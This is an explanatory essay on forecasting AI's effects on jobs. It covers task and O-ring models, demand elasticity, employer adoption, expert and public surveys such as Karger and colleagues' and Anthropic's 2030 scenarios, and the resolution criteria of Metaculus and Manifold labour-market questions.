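Computers (C) can replace people in susceptible work (L_S) but not in non-susceptible work (L_NS), which has weight β. A firm produces nothing if nobody does the non-susceptible work, however many computers it buys.

In the task model, full automation means that Lᵢ is zero for every task. Output then depends only on machines, and labour's share of income is zero. Two conditions have to hold. Machines must be able to do every task, so every bᵢ must be above zero, and they must also be the cheaper choice for each one. If a machine costs r an hour and a worker earns w, an employer gives task i to machines when

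r / bᵢ < w / aᵢ

The first condition is feasibility. The second depends on wages, which can fall. If a machine costs $2 an hour and works twice as fast as a person, the person can compete at any wage below $1 an hour. Machines could be better at everything while people kept some of the work at very low pay. People would leave work altogether only if the wage at which they could compete was lower than they would accept or could live on. ESPAI's phrase "more cheaply than human workers" could refer to present wages or to wages that machines have already pushed down.

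The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks. With an open list, n grows whenever people invent new work.

### The weakest link

When tasks are complementary, automating the others makes the last human task more valuable. Suppose a product requires ten tasks in fixed proportions, and each costs $100 when a person does it. Machines take over nine of them at $10 each. The product now costs $190, of which $100 goes to the person doing the tenth task, so labour's share falls from 100% to 53%. If the machines' price then falls to $1 per task, the product costs $109 and labour's share rises to 92%, although the person still does only one task. If a machine takes over that task too, labour's share drops to zero.

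The O-ring argument is similar but concerns quality. The economist Michael Kremer published it in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring model, the value of a product depends on the quality of all its tasks multiplied together. With ten tasks at a quality of 0.9 each, the result is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If machines raise nine of them to 0.99, the result rises to 0.82. Improving the last task, which a human still does, from 0.9 to 0.99 then adds 0.082, compared with 0.035 when the other nine were at 0.9. The firm therefore gains more than twice as much from the same improvement in the human task.

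According to Anthropic's summary of their work, Gans and Goldfarb showed that in an O-ring model, employment might not change until AI has reached all of a job's tasks to some degree. An average exposure of 50% would then affect employment differently depending on whether AI had partly reached every task or completely taken over half of them.

Keeping track of AI agents' work at Anthropic may be an early example of a remaining human task that limits production. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees built tools to monitor the agents, a task that hardly existed before. Anthropic is only one company, and an unusual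 employer, but most exposure measures could not record such a change at any employer, because they rate only whether AI can take over or speed up existing tasks. The survey in *Database with country-specific automation risk assessments for occupations* (Somers and Fouarge, 2020) did let respondents answer that workers would spend more time on a task.

One reason not to rely too heavily on the weakest-link argument is that a worker who does a valuable task may still be poorly paid. If almost anyone can do the last remaining task, competition for the job will keep the wage down, and the gains will go to customers or owners. This is why Autor and Thompson emphasise how much expertise the remaining tasks require.

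Firms can also redesign the work to remove the difficult task. Frey and Osborne describe how Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors instead of teaching robots to find their way around. Builders can make parts of a house in a factory, where robots don't have to cope with bad weather and uneven ground. A task that looks indispensable on O\*NET's list may be necessary only because of the way people do the job now.

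### Demand and employment

If machines do nine of ten equally long tasks, each unit of output needs a tenth of the labour. Employment falls by 90% only if customers buy the same amount as before. How much more they buy at a lower price depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is constant and the price falls to a tenth of its original level, sales are multiplied by 10^ε, so employment becomes 10^ε / 10 times what it was.

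The table shows employment as a percentage of its original level. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes that machines cost nothing, wages stay the same and prices fall in line with labour costs.

| Elasticity of demand | 5 of 10 tasks automated | 9 of 10 tasks automated | 10 of 10 tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sales don't change) | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
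| 1.5 | 141% | 316% | 0% |

When the price elasticity of demand is above 1, automating more tasks creates more jobs, until machines take over the last task and all the jobs disappear. An exposure score of 90% could therefore mean that employment falls by 90% or that it more than triples. An elasticity of 1.5 is unlikely to persist through a tenfold fall in price, because people eventually have enough of most things. But demand could still keep employment high for a long time in an occupation close to full automation, so a slow decline in jobs is a poor warning sign.

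Anthropic cites Hampole and colleagues, who argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but less so when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. That fits the task model, since workers can then spend the time they save on tasks that machines can't do.

Employment data so far show effects mainly among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used US payroll records up to September 2025 and found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers in those occupations remained stable. The changes were concentrated where AI automates work rather than assists with it, a distinction that exposure scores based on time savings don't make. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some evidence of slower hiring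 of workers aged 22 to 25. These findings are compatible because a graduate who isn't hired as a programmer may stay at university or take other work, and then isn't counted as an unemployed programmer.

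## From what AI can do to what employers use

Employers may keep people on a task for years, or permanently, even when they know AI can do it. Forecasters predicting when most jobs will be gone therefore have to predict employers' decisions as well as progress in AI.

### Six steps from capability to a smaller workforce

Before employers use AI, it first has to save them more in wages than it costs. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this condition in *Beyond AI Exposure* for computer vision, software that interprets images. In one example, a small bakery employs five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, less than it would cost to build and run. They estimated that only 23% of US wages for tasks computer vision could do were paid for tasks that would be cheaper to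 automate.

That percentage is now out of date because it assumed custom-built systems at the prices of the time. The reasoning still holds wherever a system has a large fixed cost. A chain with 500 bakers would save $1.44 million a year with the same cameras, so a system that is not worth buying for one employer can be profitable for another.

How much labour AI saves also depends on its reliability. Suppose a clerk takes 10 minutes to process an insurance claim, and AI does it almost for free but gets 5% of claims wrong. If checking a claim takes 6 minutes and redoing a wrong one takes 10, each claim still needs 6.5 minutes of human work on average, so the AI saves only 35% of the labour. At $30 an hour, that work costs $3.25 per claim, so the insurer should stop checking only if an average mistake costs less than $65. If the error rate fell to 1%, that threshold would rise to $305. A small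 improvement in accuracy can therefore suddenly remove a lot of human work by making checking no longer worthwhile.

Integration means connecting AI to the rest of the business. An AI paralegal needs access to client files, the firm's calendar and the court's filing system, and somebody has to set up each connection and decide what the AI may do with it. This work can be partly automated, but it also involves getting other people to agree.

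Regulation and liability can keep a person in the process even when the AI works well. A law may require a licensed professional's signature, or a firm may want a human to approve decisions because it isn't clear who is liable when the software makes a mistake. Customers may also prefer to be served by people, and a forecast of employment has to include that preference even where ESPAI excludes it.

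The last step is reorganising the work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. They described few layoffs but less hiring. If a company needs only half its staff but stops hiring instead of laying people off, it would take between six and seven years to shrink to that size with 10% of its staff leaving each year. All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, so the interviews provide little evidence about firms that tried AI and gave up, or never tried it.

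### How much employers use AI now

Even current adoption is difficult to measure. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) cite three adoption figures from US Census Bureau surveys of businesses in late 2025. The starting point they set for their model, in mid-2026, implies a fourth.

| What the figure counts | Share |
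|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Firms whose workers use generative AI in their own tasks | 23% |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Individual pieces of work done with AI, as assumed in the model | 1.4% |

The second figure is higher than the first, presumably because some employees use AI in firms that don't report using it. Weighting by employees raises the share to 32% because large firms are more likely to use AI. Estimates of adoption in the same economy therefore differ depending on whether researchers ask about use by firms or by their staff, and whether they count firms or employees.

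The last figure is far lower because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for a single task. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI now affects tasks that make up 14% of the economy's work. They then assume that people use it for 10% of the individual pieces of that work, such as one contract review in ten, which gives 1.4%. The 10% is a judgement based on the share of firms using AI, but they set it lower because most firms use AI for few tasks. The estimate is still closer to what a forecast of full automation needs than the share of firms is, since people could still do almost all the work in a country where every firm used AI.

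Businesses' forecasts of their AI adoption have improved. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares the AI use that firms predicted in the Census Bureau's survey with what they later reported between 2023 and 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their predictions. This is some evidence that firms can predict whether they will use AI in the short term, but weaker evidence that they can predict how many people they will need.

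### Three scenarios for 2030

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects combine a guess about the technology with a guess about how the economy will respond to it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030, then forecast economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050, once taking all their uncertainty into account and once assuming each scenario.

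| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI does years of research in months or days |
| Office work | AI does half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers |
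| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory in the world |
| Economists' probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters' probability | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public's probability | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

According to the instructions, the scenarios describe capabilities, not adoption, which regulation, social norms or problems with integration could delay. But a capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios therefore include the first two steps, cost and reliability, and leave the other four to the respondents' economic forecasts.

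Respondents estimated which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match, so the 14% is also not the probability that AI will be able to do everything in the rapid scenario. If software reached the rapid level while robots were still clumsy, the panel might choose either "moderate" or "rapid".

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, which is close to what many people mean by full automation. But the median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. The table compares the groups' median forecasts for that year, with growth averaged over the five years before it.

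| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Participation, overall forecast | Participation, if rapid | Annual growth, overall forecast | Annual growth, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

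The AI experts expected more growth than the economists, but their participation forecast for the rapid scenario was only one point lower than the economists'. In their written explanations for modest growth, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, the time needed to build data centres, ageing populations and trade wars.

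The median forecasts hide a lot of uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives economists' 80% interval for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5% to 61%. Each limit is the median of the limits that respondents gave. When Karger and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability distributions, participation had about a 14% chance of falling below 45% under rapid progress. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress itself gives roughly a 2% chance of both. Participation could also fall below 45% by 2050 after slower progress up to 2030, so the total chance of such a fall is higher.

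### How much of the decline is due to AI?

Karger and colleagues attribute to AI "roughly half" of the fall in labour force participation under rapid progress, or about 10 million lost jobs. Participation was 62% in February 2026, and the economists' median forecast for 2050 was 59.2% with slow progress and 55% with rapid progress. The 2.8-point fall under slow progress would thus happen anyway, mainly because the population is ageing, and AI would cause the further 4.2-point fall under rapid progress. That is about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they rounded down to 10 million.

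These are people who would leave the labour force, not jobs. The calculation also assumes that AI has no effect in the slow scenario, even though AI does half of all one-day freelance software jobs in that scenario. The US Congressional Budget Office expects participation of about 62% in 2050, almost the same as now. Measured against that projection, ageing would explain almost none of the seven-point decline.

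The sample is another reason for caution. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers also invited a group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two of the 69 economists who took part came from that group. They reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but weighting can't correct for any special interest in AI among people willing to complete such a long survey. The last answers also date from February 2026, before most of that year's progress in AI.

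### What experts disagree about

Two experts may give different forecasts because they expect different AI, or because they expect different consequences from the same AI. Karger and colleagues can distinguish these reasons because they asked for both the probability of each scenario and the outcome in it. Here are two invented forecasters of participation in 2050:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Participation if rapid | Participation otherwise | Overall forecast |
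|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 57% | 59% | 58.8% |
| Emil | 20% | 45% | 59% | 56.2% |

Their overall forecasts are 2.6 points apart. The gap would shrink to 1.2 points if Emil accepted only Dana's probability of rapid progress, and to 0.2 if he accepted only her view of its effects. Their disagreement about the effects therefore explains more of the gap.

A variance decomposition does something similar for a whole group. The textbook version splits the variance of an outcome Y, such as participation in 2050, using the scenario S:

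Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread that remains when the scenario is known. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. If experts agreed about economics and disagreed only about AI progress, telling them the scenario would remove most of their disagreement.

Karger and colleagues decomposed the differences over the long-run economic outcome and found that they came mainly from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how fast it would arrive. The participation forecasts make this plausible. Economists' median forecast for 2050 is only 4.2 points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress, but their pooled forecast for the rapid scenario alone has an 80% range of about 20 points. Some of that range reflects each economist's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between them.

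The economist Tom Cunningham argued the opposite in 2025. As Karger and colleagues summarise his view, forecasters largely agree on the economic logic but disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive. Economists with very different forecasts often use similar models, which gives some support to his view. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek have reviewed models in which growth explodes. They largely agree on the mechanisms but assume very different AI and levels of adoption.

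The survey doesn't fully refute Cunningham, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two people who agree that AI will be at the rapid level in 2030 can still disagree about the next twenty years of progress, and the decomposition would count this as a disagreement about economic effects. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent may have pictured AI that barely meets the description while another pictured something far more powerful. Disagreement about adoption is counted as economic too, because the scenarios leave adoption out. A survey that described capabilities in 2050 and asked separately how widely employers would use them could settle much of this.

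### Anthropic's model of 2030

Korinek and colleagues built a model that calculates outcomes from assumptions, rather than asking experts for them, and chose three sets of assumptions for 2030. Anthropic, whose institute published the paper, sells AI and benefits if customers and investors expect AI to do a great deal of work. The think tank Carnegie Endowment also places Korinek among "the alarmed", who believe AI will replace a large part of white-collar labour within roughly a decade. The paper attaches no probabilities to the three scenarios. It lists every assumption, so readers can reject one and see what changes.

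The model is a version of the economists' task model. In it, only "cognitive" occupations are exposed to AI. These occupations include managers, teachers, salespeople and doctors, and cover about 62% of US workers.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
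| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of assisting one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

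In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work, equal to almost half of today's cognitive work (0.30 divided by 0.624 is 48%). This is far from full automation, and 88% of the labour force still has a job. But to reach 30%, AI's share of work would have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years, from 1.4% in mid-2026.

The gain in GDP depends mainly on the product of three numbers: the share of work AI could affect, the share of that work for which people use it, and the productivity gain on each piece of work, measured as a logarithm (0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.80 in the extreme one). From the modest to the extreme scenario, the first number rises by a factor of 2.5, the second by 3 and the third by 2.7, which makes the effect about twenty times as large. The first number, which measures capability in the narrow sense, rises the least, so even a forecaster who knew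 exactly which tasks AI could do in 2030 would not know which scenario to expect.

In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than without AI, and other workers' wages are 33.6% higher. The other workers gain because their work complements what AI produces. If AI designs buildings faster, for example, construction workers have more to build. Total pay is almost the same as without AI, because the economy is 32.4% larger but labour's share of it is 45.2% instead of about 60%, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

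Several omissions could change these results. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It also assumes that firms can sell everything they can produce. Fortune (2026) objects that people who lose their jobs or income would normally spend less, which would reduce demand and do further damage. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this omission. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some outside reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, while others thought the paper might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

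### What staff and the public expect

The same team surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and used their answers as inputs to the model. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of eight listed tasks as well as a skilled professional by 2030. The eight tasks ranged from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent also expected people to use AI for 40% of the work it can do, and the middle half of the answers ran from 22% to 61%. This is an unusually direct forecast of the gap between feasibility and adoption, and it shows that the typical respondent did not expect employers to use AI wherever they could.

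The median respondent also expected a worker displaced by AI to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal job search. With the median answers as inputs, the model produces a result close to its "substantial" scenario. This result depends partly on how the researchers converted answers into inputs. They treated a respondent who expected AI to manage all eight tasks as expecting it to be able to do 95% of cognitive work, although eight tasks are a small sample of what professionals do.

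Anthropic's staff answered most of the same questions. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, reports that 1,334 employees took part and that Anthropic did not weight their answers. On average, they expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, measured in hours, while employed US adults expected 28%. When the researchers ran each person's answers through the model, the median implied growth in 2030 was 17.1% among staff and 5.4% among US adults. The staff median is higher than the 15.4% growth in the extreme scenario.

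Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this gap. Among people who already use AI at work, 59% of staff but 26% of US adults told Sacher and colleagues that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less. The staff may have a clearer view of where AI is heading, because they use the newest systems every day. But they also do work that suits AI unusually well, and their employer's success depends on AI being useful, so their experience is a poor guide to how useful AI is in hospitals or on building sites.

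The growth figures can't show whether the two groups disagree about economics, because the researchers put everyone's answers through the same economic model. The unemployment forecasts are more informative. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar. This gives some support to Cunningham, since staff and the public seem to share a rough theory of the labour market but expect different AI. However, two groups can have the same average relationship even when people within each group disagree widely about what a given level of AI would do, and the survey of economists found that kind of disagreement.

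### Why the growth forecasts are so far apart

Economists expected GDP to grow by 3.3% a year up to 2030 if AI progressed rapidly, while Anthropic's extreme scenario has growth of 15.4%. Part of the difference arises because the economists forecast a five-year average and the 15.4% is for the last twelve months before 2030. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 49% in the six years from 2024, an average of about 7% a year.

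Most of the remaining difference could come from adoption. Korinek and colleagues assume in the extreme scenario that people use AI for 60% of the work it can affect. If they used it for only 20%, as in the modest scenario, and AI were just as capable, the product of the three numbers would fall by two thirds. If the effect on GDP fell in proportion, GDP would be about 11% higher than without AI, and average growth since 2024 would be about 3.8% a year. This rough estimate is close to the economists' forecast, so someone could accept all the extreme scenario's assumptions about the technology and still agree with the economists about growth.

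The employment forecasts are closer together than the growth forecasts. For 2030, economists expected participation of about 59% and unemployment of 6% with rapid progress, which implies that about 56% of adults would have work. Korinek and colleagues' model keeps displaced workers in the labour force, so all job losses appear as unemployment. Applying the extreme scenario's 11.9% unemployment to the November 2026 participation rate of 61.8% gives about 54%. Comparing only the unemployment rates would make Anthropic's scenario look far worse for workers. But the economists' figure also includes some decline from ageing, so they expected a smaller effect from AI itself.

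The two studies also disagree about who loses work because they make different assumptions about robots. In the economists' rapid scenario, robots can work in any factory, and the median forecast for skilled trade and industrial workers falls from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050. The share of care and service workers rises from 46% to 57%. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, robots don't improve, and electricians and builders are among those who benefit. If robots did improve as quickly as software, the higher wages for physical work would give employers a stronger reason to buy them, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

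## Settling questions with employment statistics

The simplest way to settle a forecasting question about AI and jobs is to use a statistic that a government agency already publishes. Most questions in the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* work this way. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and be scored on their accuracy, opened the hub in April 2026 with 93 questions, nearly all about the US labour market up to 2035.

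### What Metaculus forecasters expect by 2035

The hub's main questions are about quantities, such as the number of people in work compared with 2025, overall and in 15 occupations. Others cover hours, wages, productivity and the prospects of new graduates. None is about when most jobs will be gone, so the hub doesn't have to choose a threshold for "most". Each forecaster gives a probability distribution, and Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

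The table shows the forecasts for 2035 as they stood on 5 December 2026. In the combined forecast, each figure has a 50% chance of falling between the two quartiles.

| Indicator in 2035 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in work, compared with 2025 | −11.3% | −2.2% | +4.5% |
| Software developers, compared with 2025 | −31.8% | −10.4% | +4.9% |
| Registered nurses, compared with 2025 | +1.4% | +11.8% | +28.7% |
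| Average weekly hours | 31.6 | 36.5 | 38.8 |
| Median hourly wage, compared with 2025 | −4.1% | +3.0% | +11.3% |
| Labour productivity, compared with 2025 | +17.5% | +27.5% | +40.2% |
| Unemployment rate of new graduates | 7.9% | 10.5% | 13.6% |
| Labour share of national income | 51.0% | 55.7% | 60.3% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by about 3% over the decade. When the hub opened, its forecasters expected a fall of about 3%. Their median forecast is now a fall of 2.2%, about five percentage points below the Bureau's projection, a difference of roughly 8 million people. The forecasters also give a one-in-four chance that employment will fall by more than 11%, or about 18 million people.

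Several forecasts have become less pessimistic since April, although AI has advanced quickly. The median forecast for weekly working hours in 2035 was 34 at launch and 35.5 by June, according to Metaculus, and is now 36.5. Forecasters previously expected the three occupations with the worst outlook to shrink by 17.2% on average, and now expect 9.6%. They may have noticed that employers were slow to cut jobs, but the group of forecasters has also grown, which may explain some of the change.

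Forecasts for individual occupations don't simply follow exposure scores. Teachers score high on exposure, but forecasters expect the number of school teachers to fall by only 3.3% because they think schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. Forecasters expect a larger fall of 6.5% for labourers and movers, whose physical work scores low on exposure, because they expect robots to improve.

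### Workers "replaced" by AI

An older Metaculus question, *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems performing…* (2024), was meant to measure AI's effect directly. It asks about "end-to-end labor" in 2030, meaning that AI does a worker's whole job. The question came out of Threshold 2030, a conference of economists, AI policy experts and forecasters in Boston. The median is 14.1% among 22 forecasters, while Metaculus gives 9.75% among 15 forecasters for the conference's own version.

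The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not count workers replaced by AI, so settling this question requires an estimate and a definition of "replaced". Suppose AI takes over all of a bookkeeper's work and the firm makes her an office manager. AI has replaced her as a bookkeeper, but she still has a job. If she retires instead and the firm never fills the post, the job disappears, but nobody is laid off.

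The forecast of 14.1% can be consistent with the hub's median forecast for 2030, a 0.9% fall in employment, because the first figure counts everyone AI replaces and the second is the net fall after people find other work. If AI replaced 14.1% of workers and 93% of them found new jobs, employment would fall by about 1%.

Metaculus' *What % of the current number of human jobs will AI systems…*, apparently an earlier draft, instead compares the amount of work AI will be doing "end-to-end at a human level" with the current number of jobs. That figure could exceed 100% without anyone being out of work. If AI translated millions of documents that nobody would have paid a person to translate, it would do the work of many additional translators without replacing any.

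### Half of all jobs

Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that other users write, has several questions about AI taking half of all jobs. Manifold's *Will AI take 50% of human jobs before 2045?* stands at 14%. It settles as YES if either of two things happens:

- U-6, a broad US unemployment rate, reaches 50%.
- The labour force participation rate falls by half from its 2024 level of 62.5%, to 31.3% or lower.

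U-6 adds two groups to the ordinary unemployed. The first consists of people who want a job and are available, and who have looked for one in the past year but not in the past four weeks. The second consists of people who work part-time because they can't get full-time work. The formula is

U-6 = (unemployed + recent searchers + involuntary part-timers) / (labour force + recent searchers)

The author first planned to use only the unemployment rate. A commenter objected that the rate excludes people who stop looking for work, and gave an example in which AI takes 60% of all jobs and half of those who lose them stop looking. The commenter put the resulting unemployment rate at 30%, but it would be higher, because the rate is a share of the labour force, which also excludes people who stop looking.

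In a hypothetical group of 100 employed workers, 60 lose their jobs. After a short search, 30 of them give up while the other 30 keep looking. The labour force is now the 40 people in work plus the 30 still looking, so the ordinary unemployment rate is 30/70, or 43%. Participation has fallen by 30%, well short of a fall by half. From a US starting rate of 62.5%, that would bring it to about 43.8%.

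U-6 depends on when the 30 gave up. During the first year they still count as recent searchers, so U-6 is (30 + 30) / (70 + 30), or 60%, and the question settles as YES. After a year without searching they drop out of both halves of the fraction, and U-6 falls to 43%, the same as ordinary unemployment. If the 60 jobs disappear gradually, only the people who gave up in the past year are included at any one time. For losses spread evenly over N years, with N at least 1, U-6 at the end is

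(30 + 30/N) / (70 + 30/N)

| Years over which 60 of 100 jobs disappear | U-6 at the end | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | YES |
| 2 | 53% | YES |
| 3 | 50% | YES |
| 5 | 47% | NO |
| 10 | 45% | NO |
| 20 | 44% | NO |

Every row has the same number of job losses, but the question resolves YES only if they happen within about three years. A forecaster therefore has to predict the speed of the losses as well as their size. Someone who expects AI to take 60% of jobs between 2030 and 2044 should bet on NO, even though that seems to conflict with the question's title.

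With slow losses, the number of jobs that must disappear before the answer is YES also depends on how many of the people who lose their jobs keep looking for work. If all or none of them do, 50 lost jobs out of 100 are enough. If half do, it takes 67. The number is highest, at 75, when a third do. It takes more lost jobs when only some people keep looking because the losses are divided between two statistics.

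The commenter suggested a better measure, the employment-to-population ratio for people aged 25 to 54. In the example, an employment ratio falls by 60% whether or not people who lose their jobs keep looking for work, and whether the job losses happen over one year or twenty. The author kept the U-6 unemployment rate and the labour force participation rate.

The Metaculus question *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 50% before 2027?* (will_aldred, 2024) uses the ratio for all adults, and forecasters put the chance at 0.3%. The ratio was 59.3% in November 2026, so the question will almost certainly settle as NO, without anyone having to interpret the result.

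U-6 also conflicts with Manifold's fine print, which excludes changes in working hours, such as a cut from 40 hours a week to 20. U-6 includes people who want full-time work but can get only part-time work. If employers cut half of all workers to 20 hours against their wishes, U-6 would reach 50% even though nobody had lost a job.

### A misprint and a cancelled question

One version of Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?* has the wrong participation threshold. It requires a 50% fall from 62.5% but gives the result as 46.9% instead of 31.3%. A 25% fall would leave 46.9%, and Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 25% of human jobs?* has the same detailed criteria, so someone probably copied the number from one question to the other.

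The mistake could change the answer. In the example with slow losses, participation ends at 43.8%, so the question would settle as YES under the printed number (46.9%) and NO under the printed percentage (which implies 31.3%). Economists gave a range of 45.5% to 61% for 2050 under rapid AI progress. A threshold of 46.9% is just inside that range, whereas 31.3% is far below it.

The version listed by Manifold has the correct figure, but its author cancelled it by settling it as N/A, saying the wording was unclear. The question asked "before what year" and offered a list of years, so more than one answer could be true. If half of all jobs were gone in 2028, for example, "before 2030", "before 2035" and "before 2100" would all be correct. The author had added a note that only the earliest correct year would count.

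The replacement, Manifold's *In what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?*, solves this problem by using decades that don't overlap. But it leaves out the participation figure and requires only that the rate drop "by 50% or more". Most readers will take this to mean a fall by half, to 31.3%, though a few could read it as a fall of 50 percentage points, to 12.5%. The figure in the original question, although wrong, made it clear that the author meant a relative fall.

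The decade question covers only 2030 to 2099 and has no "never" option. Traders give 22% to the 2030s and 22% to the 2040s, which implies about 33% by the start of 2045 if the probability is spread evenly within each decade. On the yes-or-no question, traders give 14% by the same date. The two could be consistent if traders thought the event had only a 42% chance of happening this century, since 42% of 33% is 14%. Quoting the decade question's expected date of 2058 without saying that it assumes the event happens this century would make traders seem much more confident than they are.

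The dates are also unreliable. Manifold's *In what year will AI take 90% of human jobs?* applies the same rules with a threshold of 90%, and its expected date is November 2057, about five months before the date for 50%. The 90% threshold cannot be met first, because anything that meets it also meets the 50% threshold. Each question has only three or four traders, so the dates contain very little information. The wording is still a useful example, because the same criteria would cause the same problems in a question with thousands of traders.

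### Was it AI?

Manifold's questions have "AI" in their titles but not in the conditions that settle them, so a pandemic or a war that pushed U-6 to 50% would count as AI taking half of all jobs. Conversely, if AI took over half of today's jobs and the people who had done them all moved into new ones, neither statistic would change much, so the automation would not be counted.

Leaving the cause out of the criteria may not matter much for a threshold as high as 50%, since few events other than automation could put half the workforce out of work for long. It matters more for the Metaculus forecast of −2.2%, because an ordinary recession or a change in immigration could easily have an effect of that size. Metaculus admits that AI can't be the only cause of the changes it forecasts, but argues that AI is the main one. Its evidence is the 3% growth in the official projections, the written reasoning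 of its professional forecasters, and two conditional questions.

One conditional question is about employment if AI stops improving on benchmarks and stays at roughly its 2026 level, and the other is about employment if the economy grows. The table compares the answers for 2035 with the main forecast.

| Forecast of employment in 2035, compared with 2025 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
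|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | −11.3% | −2.2% | +4.5% |
| If the economy grows | −10.0% | −1.2% | +5.2% |
| If AI stagnates | −5.2% | +0.7% | +6.0% |

The main forecast and the forecast with stagnating AI differ by 2.9 points, a little more than half of the 5.2-point gap between the hub and the official projections. The other 2.3 points remain even if AI stops improving, so future AI progress does not explain the whole gap. The remainder may reflect the spread of existing AI, or the forecasters may be more pessimistic than the Bureau about other things.

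Further AI progress lowers the upper quartile of the employment forecasts by only 1.5 points, but the lower quartile by about 6. Forecasters therefore think better AI probably won't change total employment very much but could reduce it a great deal.

Different expectations about AI progress explain much of the disagreement among forecasters. Metaculus measures this disagreement by how far the average forecaster's distribution is from the combined one. The distance is equivalent to 6.6 points of employment in the main question, and falls to 4.0 points when forecasters assume that AI stagnates. It doesn't fall when they assume that the economy grows.

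These comparisons are rough. Different numbers of forecasters answered each question (61 for the main one, 41 for growth and 48 for stagnation), and Metaculus plans to compare answers from the same people. The main forecast already includes some chance that AI stagnates, which makes the effect of continued progress look smaller. A war or financial crash might also both stall AI and destroy jobs. Employment would then be low for other reasons, and the comparison would again understate AI's effect.

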